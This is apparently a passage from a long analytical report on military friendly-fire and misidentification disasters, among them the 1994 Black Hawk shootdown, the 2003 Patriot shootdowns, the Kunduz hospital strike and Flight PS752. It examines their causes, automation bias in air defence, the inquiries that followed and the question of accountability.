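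Pilots also had standing orders to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to Duke, which would have given headquarters time to check. Wickson and May had read the orders but did not call him. Duke heard them talking to a controller and did not intervene. He testified that he did not think they had committed to an attack, and that he was surprised by how quickly they acted.

A week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored Duke's order to break off a pursuit, and the director of operations had told their representative that Duke's word was final. The task force commander blamed the haste on 14 April partly on rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had scored the operation's only kill and had two aircraft due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The Air Force had admonished him and moved him out of command over the shootdown, so he is not a neutral witness. But other officials also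 told GAO that F-15 discipline was poor.

### What the IFF sets should have shown

An F-15 could send IFF questions in four modes. The Black Hawks and the fighters were using them differently:

| Mode | Purpose | Black Hawks | F-15s |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | General friendly code, 32 possible | Sent the code for outside the zone | Set to the code for inside the zone |
| II | Code for an individual aircraft, 4,096 possible | Sent the correct code | Not in the pilots' plan, although the orders made it a primary check |
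| III | Military and civilian traffic | Not used in the zone | Not used in the zone |
| IV | Encrypted | Equipped to reply, but nobody could establish whether they did | Wickson reported one positive reply, then none |

The general who led the Air Force's accident board blamed the missing Mode I reply on the helicopters' wrong code. GAO disagreed. An Air Force task force had worked through the settings that Wickson described and found that on two of his attempts the F-15 should have displayed any Mode I or II reply, whatever the code. The AWACS began receiving such replies from the helicopters intermittently about seven minutes before the shootdown. The replies became more frequent and then continued without a break for two minutes. In the last two minutes the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

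On the day of the shootdown, Wickson said that his first attempt in Mode IV had brought a positive reply. Nine days later he told the board that the reply had lasted only a second and called it an "anomaly". Tests found nothing wrong with his equipment, though May's set could not display the test signals in Mode IV. The crash had destroyed one helicopter's transponder, and engineers could tell only that the other had been switched on. If Wickson's first statement was accurate, he received good evidence that the aircraft were friendly but gave more weight to the lack of later replies, which was weaker evidence.

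### Fourteen officers and one trial

The task force commander began a safety investigation that day. Within hours, the secretary of defense replaced it with an accident board, which could make more of its findings public. The board took testimony from 137 witnesses in 42 days. Its president described a chain of events: unclear guidance from the task force, units that misunderstood their responsibilities, poor coordination between Army helicopters and Air Force fighters, mistakes by the AWACS crew, Wickson's misidentification, and May's failure to say that he had not identified the helicopters.

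GAO accepted the chain of events in the board's report but found that the board had omitted the pilots' duty to call Duke. The board had also repeated a former commander's statement that Duke had no power to make decisions, although better-placed witnesses contradicted it. GAO thought a fuller report might have raised more questions about the pilots and Duke during the later disciplinary proceedings.

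Two Air Force commands examined the conduct of 14 officers. A court martial tried Captain Jim Wang, who supervised the AWACS controllers, for dereliction of duty and acquitted him. Of the other 13 officers, one received a reprimand as formal nonjudicial punishment, nine received administrative letters, and three faced no action.

In the other cases, officials kept shifting responsibility to somebody else. The officer who examined the AWACS crew advised against charges of negligent homicide, reasoning that the pilots' misidentification was an unforeseeable intervening act. Another officer charged May with negligent homicide. A military judge then recommended dropping the case because Wickson had probably announced the attack before May answered, which relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters. Wickson testified at that hearing under immunity and received a letter of reprimand.

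In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing at which relatives of the dead raised their concerns, the Air Force chief of staff took further action, barring both pilots from flying duties for three years and three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least as long. GAO found no evidence that senior officials had improperly influenced the proceedings, but could not rule it out because the Pentagon refused to let GAO interview the officers who had made the decisions.

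### Practical drift

Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, wrote a book about the case, *Friendly Fire* (2000). He explains the case by "practical drift", the slow movement of local habits away from written rules.

Planners first write rules for a whole operation, designed for the moments when its parts must work closely together. On most days those moments don't come. Each unit finds that some rule takes time and seems to achieve nothing, so it adopts a more convenient habit. Nothing bad happens, and the habit becomes normal. But each unit still expects the others to follow the written rules, and the mismatch stays hidden until the units suddenly depend on one another.

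The helicopters' IFF code fits this well. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept using the code for flights outside the zone while flying inside it, and that nobody had ever told them this was wrong. The fighter pilots were working under a rule that they would be the first to enter the zone. The operation had run for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 flying hours without a major accident, so every unit had what looked like good evidence that its own way of working was safe.

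The theory is less convincing about the missing call to Duke. A legal adviser to the accident board told GAO that calling him "may not have been common practice", which sounds like drift. But the director of operations had restated the rule at a meeting only a week before, and officials said the fighter pilots all knew about it, though GAO could not establish that May had attended. If the pilots knew the rule and chose to ignore it, they disobeyed it, and a general tendency for habits to loosen does not explain much.

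### Leveson's control model

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis she supervised, sets out the theory. In this theory, an organisation is a hierarchy in which each level limits what the level below may do and receives feedback about what is actually happening. To keep control, a level needs a goal, a means of acting, a way of observing the result, and an accurate picture of whatever it controls. Most accidents happen because that picture is wrong. An accident can happen even when no component fails, because components that each work properly can be dangerous in combination.

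Applied to the facts that GAO collected, the model gives roughly this:

| Level | Constraint to enforce | Missing feedback | Mistaken picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force headquarters | Coordinate helicopters and fighters | Firm helicopter times, and advice from an F-15 pilot on the staff | Its units understood their responsibilities |
| Duke | Stop an unsafe attack | A call from the pilots | The pilots had not yet decided to attack |
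| F-15 pilots | Fire only at an aircraft they have identified | Any word from the AWACS or the helicopters, and a longer look | The helicopters were Iraqi |

Snook's theory explains how people gradually stop following rules over months or years. Leveson's model is more useful for finding where people were acting without information, and it leads directly to remedies. Commanders adopted several such remedies, starting the day after the shootdown. They put helicopter flight times into the daily order, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on the rotor blades. They also required every aircraft to get spoken confirmation that its Mode IV was working before it entered the zone. A similar check might have prevented the Tornado shootdown in 2003.

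### Is anyone answerable?

McCarthy lists "blame is the enemy of safety" among the model's assumptions. To someone who lost a relative on the Black Hawks, this may sound like permission to be careless. An official familiar with the inquiry counted more than 130 mistakes, yet the only trial ended in an acquittal. If every mistake is a product of its surroundings, it is hard to see how anyone could be at fault. And the pilots could have acted differently, since they had read the order and had time to ask.

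Defenders of systems accounts reply that explaining an action does not excuse it. One inquiry can look for ways to prevent the next accident while another considers who deserves punishment. Looking at the whole system can also make more people answerable, because it includes those who set the conditions for the mistake. For example, the task force commander had repeatedly asked for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, and said that the general in charge of the 17th Air Force told him none could be spared. The Air Force provided one after the shootdown. An investigator who looked only for the last person to make a mistake would not have examined the earlier decision not to provide one.

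The reply is a good one, and the disciplinary proceedings support it, since military lawyers there let responsibility slip from one officer to the next without using systems theory. But it works only if the analyst also asks which person held each duty. McCarthy's thesis mostly names offices rather than people. For instance, it finds that the "Land Operations Command" failed to coordinate with its air counterpart, but does not identify anyone who could be reprimanded for this.

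### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

In 2003 the United States and its allies sent about 60 Patriot fire units to Iraq and its neighbours. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, their job was to stop ballistic missiles. They were not generally assigned to shoot at aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

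Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The best account of the causes is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. Patriot's software classified the jet as a missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending towards a runway met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, to match what Iraq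 was known to have, which makes the error a design fault rather than a software defect.

A working IFF set would still have prevented the attack. The battery interrogated the Tornado in Mode 4 (the same as Mode IV) and got no reply. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF signal during the mission. The most likely reason was a power failure that did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but it could not help a crew who thought theirs was working. McCarthy adds that somebody should have noticed the failure during the mission, because controllers commonly interrogate aircraft as they enter controlled airspace.

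The battery could have tried the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used, if it had loaded the codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But a Tornado with a failed power supply might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. They could not see the picture of the airspace that other units shared. McCarthy points out that the voice relay was too slow for asking about a single track with a minute left. But headquarters could have used it days earlier to tell the crew to narrow the missile criteria, which the crew could have entered by hand.

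The isolated battery was allowed to fire in self-defence, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery had been left in place without its links because troops nearby needed protection from ballistic missiles. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but a crew must not wait if the missile is real.

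### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next day, south of Najaf, a radar locked on to an F-16 and the pilot fired at the radar, which belonged to a different Patriot battery. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the weapon was an AGM-88, an anti-radiation missile. It hit the radar, but nobody was hurt. Central Command said only that the radar had locked on to the jet, while the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery was preparing to fire.

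The Air Force maintained that the pilot had not known the radar was American. Other pilots expressed little regret. "The Patriots scared the Hell out of us," one said, according to the historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted on the military blog Trench Art. Robert Riggs, an embedded television reporter whose account appears in the AI Incident Database, described Patriot crews looking at "spurious targets" that the system identified as incoming ballistic missiles, and wondering which were real.

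Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, named Patriots among his top concerns in his last e-mail home (UPI, 2003). On 2 April a Patriot shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala as he was returning to his carrier. The two accounts of how it happened don't entirely agree.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of how the jet was shot down. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which labelled the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each report made everyone else "increasingly confident". The command centre then ordered two missiles to be launched. The summary does not explain why the batteries mistook the jet for a missile.

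Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different explanation. John Hawley is an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and took part in the Army's review after the war. In his account, interference between radars produced a false track with no aircraft behind it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired, but the software stayed in automatic mode. When the track appeared, the officer directing the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile switched on its own seeker as it approached the predicted position, searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile, and found White's F/A-18.

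Hawley's version is more persuasive on the cause because it explains how a ballistic missile could appear where there was only a jet. It also shows how a safeguard can backfire. The standby order seemed to let the battalion decide whether to fire, but in practice a routine instruction was enough to trigger the launch. Both accounts are consistent with the view that two batteries with the same kind of radar and the same software can make the same mistake, so agreement between them was much weaker evidence than the crews assumed.

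The accounts also differ on blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported, without further detail, that the investigation had found breaches of launch procedure. Central Command said no discipline was warranted. According to Hawley, an Army board had recommended that the officer who directed the battalion receive a general's reprimand for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

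### Four false targets for nine real ones

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during 30 days of war. These figures show why a very accurate system could still be dangerous. Nobody has published the rate at which Patriot misclassified friendly aircraft, so suppose that it was one sortie in 10,000. Then

41,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 4 false targets.

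A crew that saw a missile on the screen would have been looking at a real one with a probability of

9 / (9 + 4.1) ≈ 69 per cent.

Nearly one warning in three would have been about a friendly aircraft, even though the software was right about 99.99 per cent of friendly sorties. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported six more missiles that Patriots did not engage because of where they were going to land. Including them raises the share of warnings about real missiles only to 79 per cent.

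If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, with the same software and error rate, the probability that a target shown as a missile really was one would have been 900 / 904.1, or 99.5 per cent. A crew that paused to question the display would have put lives at risk. Engineers had designed Patriot's automatic operation for such heavy missile attacks. In 2003, however, friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

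The assumed rate is also harder to meet than it looks, because many batteries could observe the same flight. The board estimated that there could be millions of observations of friendly aircraft. With two million, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 200 false targets. Limiting them to four would require a rate of one in 500,000.

A second, independent check that caught 19 out of 20 false targets would cut the expected number from four to 0.2. But the battery that hit the Tornado had no such check. The missing Mode 4 reply had already counted towards classifying the aircraft as a missile, so the crew could learn nothing new by looking at it again.

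### What the inquiries blamed

Britain and the United States both published their findings on the Tornado on 14 May 2004. The RAF board had worked in parallel with the U.S. Army's investigators and praised their openness, so the two sides shared much of their evidence. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". But the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

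| Inquiry | Subject | Main causes | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF board, summarised by the Ministry of Defence | Tornado | Eight contributory factors, including missile criteria, training, isolation, IFF and the planned route | The Patriot crew had followed their rules |
| Central Command, in American Forces Press Service | Tornado | Failure of the aircraft's IFF | No negligence and no discipline |
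| Central Command, in The Washington Post | F/A-18 | Two batteries and a command centre all took the jet for a missile | No discipline |
| Defense Science Board | Patriot's performance in the war, including all three incidents | Poor Mode 4, weak sharing of information, too much automation | Outside its task |

The RAF board's account is better than Central Command's short statement because it found fault on both sides. A failed transponder explains why the Tornado did not answer IFF, but not why a descending aircraft that gave no answer was classified as a missile. The board also criticised how the coalition managed its airspace, which was the job of an American-led air operations centre. The procedures for returning aircraft ignored where the Patriots were, and the instructions available to aircrew for flying without IFF were misleading. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft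 should exchange an IFF question and answer with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every kind of failure.

The Defense Science Board focused on what the Army should change in Patriot and its planned successor, so it paid less attention to who did what. It judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success", with eight of the nine interceptions confirmed and the ninth probable. But it found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had mustered the will to fix it. The links and software that Patriot, AWACS and Aegis needed to share and match their tracks were "simply not there", although people assumed the systems did this routinely. A battery could be "very much alone", isolated even from its own headquarters. The board also admitted that there was often too little data to establish exactly what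 had failed.

### Crews trained to trust the machine

The board's remaining criticism was that Patriot ran largely by itself while its operators learned to trust it. Hawley had been warning the Army about this for years. He says engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, where its rules were too "brittle" to handle ambiguous cases. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

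During the Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because ballistic missiles come too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. The Army came home convinced that automatic mode worked, but it had very little basis for this confidence because Patriot's real success rate in the war was doubtful. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the known dangers of automation in air defence, but he could not persuade the developers of the system and its training to be more careful. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that his paper had predicted everything.

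In 2004 a general at the Army's air defence school asked how a crew could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this. An operator who only supervises a machine loses track of the situation and gradually loses the skill to take over. Practising standard drills doesn't help much, because a person is needed only when something unusual happens. The crews of 2003 did what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley concludes that a system supervised by a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode the console is set to.

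He has an interest in showing that he was right, but the RAF board and the Defense Science Board had already found that the Army taught its crews to trust the system. Experiments have since measured the same tendency, known as automation bias, in other settings. None of the inquiries established how often Patriot crews had rejected a false target, and without that figure, no one can say how far the training was to blame.

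The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the battery, with new software, displays and training to support them. Hawley agrees that they need more control, but doubts that adding a person achieves much unless that person has the time and skill to recognise an error. Patriot already had a person who could intervene. Its maker, Raytheon, has described the system as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. People also misidentify targets without automation, as the F-15 pilots did. CNA, a research organisation that works for the U.S. military, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification (CNA, 2018).

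Immediately after White's death, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Patriots fired no more missiles in that war. The restriction would probably have prevented both shootdowns, but Hawley notes that asking permission often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq happened to launch no more missiles that threatened a defended area. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

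By then the Army had also accepted that the system could be wrong. It had added oversight to the decision to fire, put cases like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to question how the software had classified a track. But it had not made the training much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred during tests of new Patriot software, especially when testers departed from the script.

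## 2015 to 2020: the Kunduz hospital and Flight PS752

When equipment or communications partly fail, crews often have to infer missing information, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship whose data link had failed destroyed a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing 42 people. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. By Iran's account, the unit's radar was misaligned and its crew could not reach their command.

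### An open field in Kunduz

The Taliban captured Kunduz on 28 September 2015. Two nights later, American special forces and Afghan troops fought their way back in and occupied the police chief's compound. They expected to stay for 24 hours, but on 2 October they were still there and had hardly slept for almost four days. About 900 metres away, the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) was running a trauma hospital that treated the wounded of both sides.

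The most detailed account of what followed is U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), by a team under Major General William Hickman. On 2 October the aircraft protecting the ground force used up its ammunition, so commanders launched the next one, an AC-130U, 69 minutes early. The AC-130U is a large gunship that circles its target. The crew took off knowing the ground force's position, call sign and radio frequency, but without their usual briefing or any chart of protected sites. At 18:47 a staff officer emailed them updated material that included the hospital's location. The aircraft's data link failed at 21:09, before the email had arrived. Nobody at headquarters checked that the crew had received the email or tried to pass on its contents by radio.

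At 22:20 the gunship moved away from the city to avoid a threat from the ground. From its new orbit, the crew could not locate a point on the ground as precisely. The published report redacts the distances, but the same pointing error shifts a camera's aim further at longer range. A camera that is one degree off points about 90 metres to the side of its target from five kilometres away, and about 350 metres from 20 kilometres.

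Afghan troops were planning to clear a compound of the National Directorate of Security, Afghanistan's intelligence service, that they believed the Taliban held. An American controller, who directed aircraft by radio, sent the compound's coordinates to the gunship. The gunship's television camera operator entered them and saw an open field, 329 metres from the right building. He searched nearby and found a large compound, which was the hospital. "Unless the grids are off, this is the only large complex in the area," he said. The fire control officer moved the target in the computer to this compound because it was "most likely what it is".

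The navigator told the controller that the coordinates led to a field and asked whether the large compound was the target. The controller said yes 15 seconds later. According to Hickman's summary, the controller had in that time asked the ground commander, who had asked the Afghans. Neither American could see the target from the police compound, and they did not tell the gunship's crew that they couldn't. When the navigator reported nine men in the compound, the controller answered at once that the Taliban held it and the nine were therefore hostile.

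The gunship then returned to a position over the city, where its sensors were more accurate, and the camera operator entered the coordinates again. This time he saw a different building that looked to him like "a county prison with cells". It was the real target, about 400 metres from the hospital. He told the crew that he wanted to be completely sure of the compound before they declared anybody hostile. The navigator said "Copy" and the pilot did not answer. The navigator told the controller again that the coordinates led to an open field, and never mentioned what the camera operator had just seen.

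Instead the crew asked for a description. The controller, relying on the Afghans and an interpreter, described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. Hickman's team noted that the description fitted a typical Afghan urban area. Only the gate could distinguish the two compounds, and it matched the wrong one. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the intelligence compound had a vehicle gate only on the south. One crew member later wrote that they then knew "with 100% certainty" that they had the right place. The crew followed the description even though the coordinates indicated the intelligence compound, and did not tell the ground force that the two disagreed.

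Shortly before 02:08 the ground commander heard gunfire and concluded that the Taliban had pinned down the Afghan convoy on its way to the compound. The convoy was nine kilometres away, beside the airfield, and nobody was shooting at it. The commander asked the gunship to attack. The navigator asked whether the target was the large T-shaped building, and the controller, who had never seen it, said it was. Hickman criticised the navigator for asking such leading questions and the controller for using vague phrases such as "soften the target", which had confused the crew.

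The gunship fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes.

### Why the no-strike list did not stop the attack

The hospital had been on the U.S. military's no-strike list since October 2014. In the days before the attack, MSF also sent the hospital's location to several headquarters, and at least 35 people received it by email. But the list protects a building only if someone checks the weapon's aim point against it before firing.

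In Kunduz, nobody could make that comparison without asking someone else for information. The gunship's crew knew where the guns were aimed, but had no list on board and did not radio headquarters for one. The staff at headquarters, who had the list, did not know where the guns were aimed. They thought the Afghans were heading for a prison in the south of the city and had sent a drone to watch it. An officer on the gunship did not read the hospital's coordinates to headquarters until 02:07. Nobody acknowledged them or plotted them on a map, and the gunship opened fire less than a minute later.

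An earlier check might also have failed. The rules for approving ground operations did not require planners to consult the list, and they did not. If they had looked up the intended target's coordinates, they would have found no problem, because the intelligence compound was not a protected site. At best they would have learned that there was a hospital 400 metres away, a good reason to take more care over a vague description. Hickman thought this knowledge would have reduced the risk of confusion.

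MSF had laid two of its flags on the hospital's roof, but the building had no red cross or red crescent. Hickman thought such a symbol might have prevented the attack. At least one member of the crew had watched the hospital on an earlier mission without realising what it was.

MSF telephoned the special operations headquarters at 02:19. Staff there asked the gunship what it was hitting, but did not order it to stop. They seem to have thought it was firing at something north of the hospital. On the aircraft's recording, a speaker whose identity is redacted named the trauma centre and asked for confirmation that the fire was hitting only armed people to the north of it. The reply was that all the fire was hitting the T-shaped building and its compound. Neither side realised they were talking about the same building. An officer worked this out at 02:33, and the firing stopped about five minutes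 later, 19 minutes after MSF's first call.

### Sixteen people and no court martial

In November 2015, General John Campbell, who commanded U.S. forces in Afghanistan, called the attack an accident "caused primarily by human error" (Connecticut Public, 2015). Central Command (CENTCOM) released a censored version of the full report the following April. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* attributes the attack to human errors, "compounded by process and equipment failures". At a press conference, General Joseph Votel, the head of CENTCOM, also mentioned the stress of combat (Garamone, 2016, *Centcom Commander*).

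The order of blame seems right. The failed data link left the crew without a map of protected sites, but it did not stop the navigator from passing on what the camera operator had seen. Hickman also found that the ground commander and the aircraft's commander both broke the rules of engagement. Neither saw a hostile act from anyone in the compound during 68 minutes of observation.

Commanders disciplined 16 people, including a general, over the Kunduz hospital strike. They suspended some, removed one officer from command, and gave others reprimands, counselling or retraining. They did not court-martial anybody, Eckel (2016) reported in *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime*. CENTCOM explained that the errors were unintentional and that the label "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan had earlier said that the strike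 might amount to a war crime.

MSF wanted an independent investigation. An international fact-finding commission under the Geneva Conventions could investigate only with the consent of all the parties, and the United States had not agreed, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016). MSF's American section, Doctors Without Borders (2016), counted 42 dead, including 14 MSF staff, while Hickman had counted at least 30. Meinie Nicolai, the president of MSF Belgium, called it "incomprehensible" that nobody had called off the attack.

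MSF had good grounds for its demand. Campbell had appointed Hickman from outside Afghanistan to get an objective view, and Hickman's report is severe. But Campbell's headquarters was among those that had received the hospital's location. Campbell approved Hickman's answers to the questions he had set, rejected several broader findings as unrelated to the "proximate cause" of the strike, and replaced the recommendations with his own version. Censors blacked out much of what he rejected, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was unrelated.

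### A radar turned by 105 degrees

Flight PS752 left Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport for Kyiv a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. Iranian air defence units expected the United States to strike back. At about 06:14 local time, a unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular army, fired two missiles at the airliner. Iran denied shooting it down for three days and then blamed human error.

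The unit had a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles. Its radar measures the direction of a target relative to the vehicle. To turn this into a compass bearing, the crew must tell the system which way the vehicle is facing, and they must do so again whenever they move it. According to The National, Iranian investigators said that the unit had moved and that nobody had reoriented it properly. Everything on the operator's screen therefore appeared in the wrong direction by the same angle:

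displayed bearing = true bearing + error

Bearings run clockwise from north, so 90 degrees is east and 180 is south. Iran's *Factual Report*, from July 2020, puts the error at 107 degrees and the target's displayed bearing at 250 degrees, with a course of 52 degrees. Subtracting the error gives

true bearing = 250 − 107 = 143 degrees,

true course = 52 − 107 = −55, or 305 degrees.

So an airliner to the south-east of the unit, flying north-west, appeared on the screen as an object to the south-west, flying north-east. The crew was waiting for an American attack, and Iraq and its American bases lay to the south-west, whereas the airport lay to the south-east. Iran's final report, which the French investigation bureau's page *Accident to the Boeing 737 registered UR-PSR operated by Air Ukraine International* dates to March 2021, reduced the error by only two degrees, to 105 degrees.

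The *Factual Report* describes the misalignment as the start of a "hazard chain" that other precautions could still have broken. But the crew could not communicate with their command centre, mistook the airliner for a threat and fired twice without approval. AIN (2020) reported that this breached Iran's own procedures. The investigators also confirmed that the airliner's transponder was working and civilian air traffic control was receiving its signals. As with the no-strike list in Kunduz, people elsewhere had information that could have prevented the attack.

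Iran attributed the wrong direction to a misaligned radar. That explanation is consistent, but it does not fully explain the decision to fire. Misalignment rotates the radar picture around the vehicle without changing distance, height or speed, so the operator should still have been able to see that the supposed missile was climbing, as an airliner does after take-off. A fixed error also affects every aircraft equally, and other flights had left the same airport that night, so the misalignment alone cannot explain why the operator fired at this one.

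### Canada's answer

Canada, which had lost 57 citizens, set up a Forensic Team to examine the available evidence, but had no access to the missile unit, its crew or its commanders. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, published in June 2021, accepted parts of Iran's account. It concluded that the operator had fired deliberately but had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. It also agreed that an error of 105 degrees would have made the aircraft appear to come from Iraq.

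The Forensic Team disagreed with Iran about how far up the chain of command responsibility went. The unit had been in place for about six hours, and in that time the operator had probably failed either to align it or to notice that it was misaligned. His immediate commanders should have noticed too. Such a unit would normally be part of a larger network, whose other units would have shown the same aircraft in a different place. Iran's rules required crews to consult their command to tell airliners from threats, so the team inferred that the crew had very likely spoken to their command about earlier departures that night. If so, somebody had several opportunities to notice that airliners were appearing on the wrong side of the screen.

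The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the unit followed its rules, which its crew eventually broke. The Forensic Team could not check this assumption because Iran disclosed nothing about the steps the operator took to identify the aircraft, or about his training and supervision. The team noted that Iran considered these matters outside the scope of its final report. The report therefore identified one man's mistake but did not examine the organisation that had trained him, placed him near a busy airport and left the airport open.

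Canada's conclusion that the operator probably made a mistake was the one that helped Iran most, and it is more credible because Canada had an interest in finding fault with Iran. An Ontario court had decided the month before that the attack was intentional and an act of terrorism, but Iran did not take part in that case, so nobody contested the families' evidence.

### The proceedings so far

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, acting together as the affected states, gave up on negotiations with Iran in January 2022 and then began two separate cases against it. They brought one before the International Court of Justice, relying in their *Joint Application Instituting Proceedings* (2023) on the Montreal Convention, a treaty against attacks on civil aviation. They accuse Iran of failing to take "all practicable measures" to prevent the attack and of investigating it badly, as Al-Monitor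 (2023) reported. They brought the other before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, under a rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. Iran disputes the authority of both bodies to hear the cases.

The families' association keeps a chronology, PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*, from which most of the following comes.

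| Forum | What it is deciding | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario Superior Court | Whether the attack was terrorism under Canadian law | Ruled in May 2021 that it was, and awarded C$107 million in January 2022 |
| Iranian military court | Criminal charges against personnel | Sentenced ten people in April 2023 |
| International Criminal Court | The families' request for an examination of individual responsibility, made in September 2022 | The prosecutor has announced no investigation |
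| International Court of Justice, Montreal Convention | Whether Iran failed to prevent, investigate and punish the attack | Iran objected in January 2025, which suspended the main case. The four states replied in May |
| ICAO Council | Whether Iran illegally used weapons against a civil aircraft | Accepted jurisdiction on 17 March 2025, then paused the case when Iran appealed |
| International Court of Justice, appeal | Whether the ICAO Council has jurisdiction | The four states filed their counter-memorial on 27 March 2026 |

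The affected states' joint group called the Iranian trial a "sham", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Iran files UN court case against Ukraine, Canada, Sweden and UK*. The families objected that it had convicted only lower-ranking personnel, not senior officials.

Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026) describes the counter-memorial, which deals only with the ICAO Council's jurisdiction. By August 2026 the association's chronology listed no International Court of Justice ruling in either case. So more than six years after the attack, no international body had begun to weigh the evidence of what happened at the missile unit.

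### Who held the recordings

In both cases, the force that fired also held the best evidence. The United States gave its recordings to its own investigators and published a censored report. Iran published a short account of the air defence unit's actions and withheld the rest of its evidence.

The gunship recorded its video, its radio and the crew's conversations, so Hickman could check what people told him. For example, the ground commander said that he had located the Afghan convoy before authorising the attack, but the video, the radio transcript and the tracking data were inconsistent with this. The recording also strongly supports the finding that the crew did not know they were firing at a hospital, because they spent much of an hour discussing which compound was the target without anyone suggesting that it might be a hospital. MSF believed that the attack had lasted about an hour,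 but the recording showed that it lasted about half that.

The investigation could not establish how the fatal description arose. The Afghans, the interpreter and the ground commander had talked at the police compound, away from the aircraft's microphones, so investigators had only those people's memories to rely on. In its list of open questions, MSF (Doctors Without Borders) asked what description the Afghans had given and who, if anyone, could see the target. It also wanted to know how many warnings the military had received during the attack.

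Even a good recording did not guarantee a good judgement. A few hours after the attack, an officer reviewed the gunship's recording with a military lawyer and concluded that the strike was procedurally correct. The crew had asked for confirmation of the target and received it. Hickman reached a different conclusion because he also compared the recording with the map, the convoy's position and the rules of engagement. Outsiders cannot repeat the whole comparison because the censors removed most of the times from the published version.

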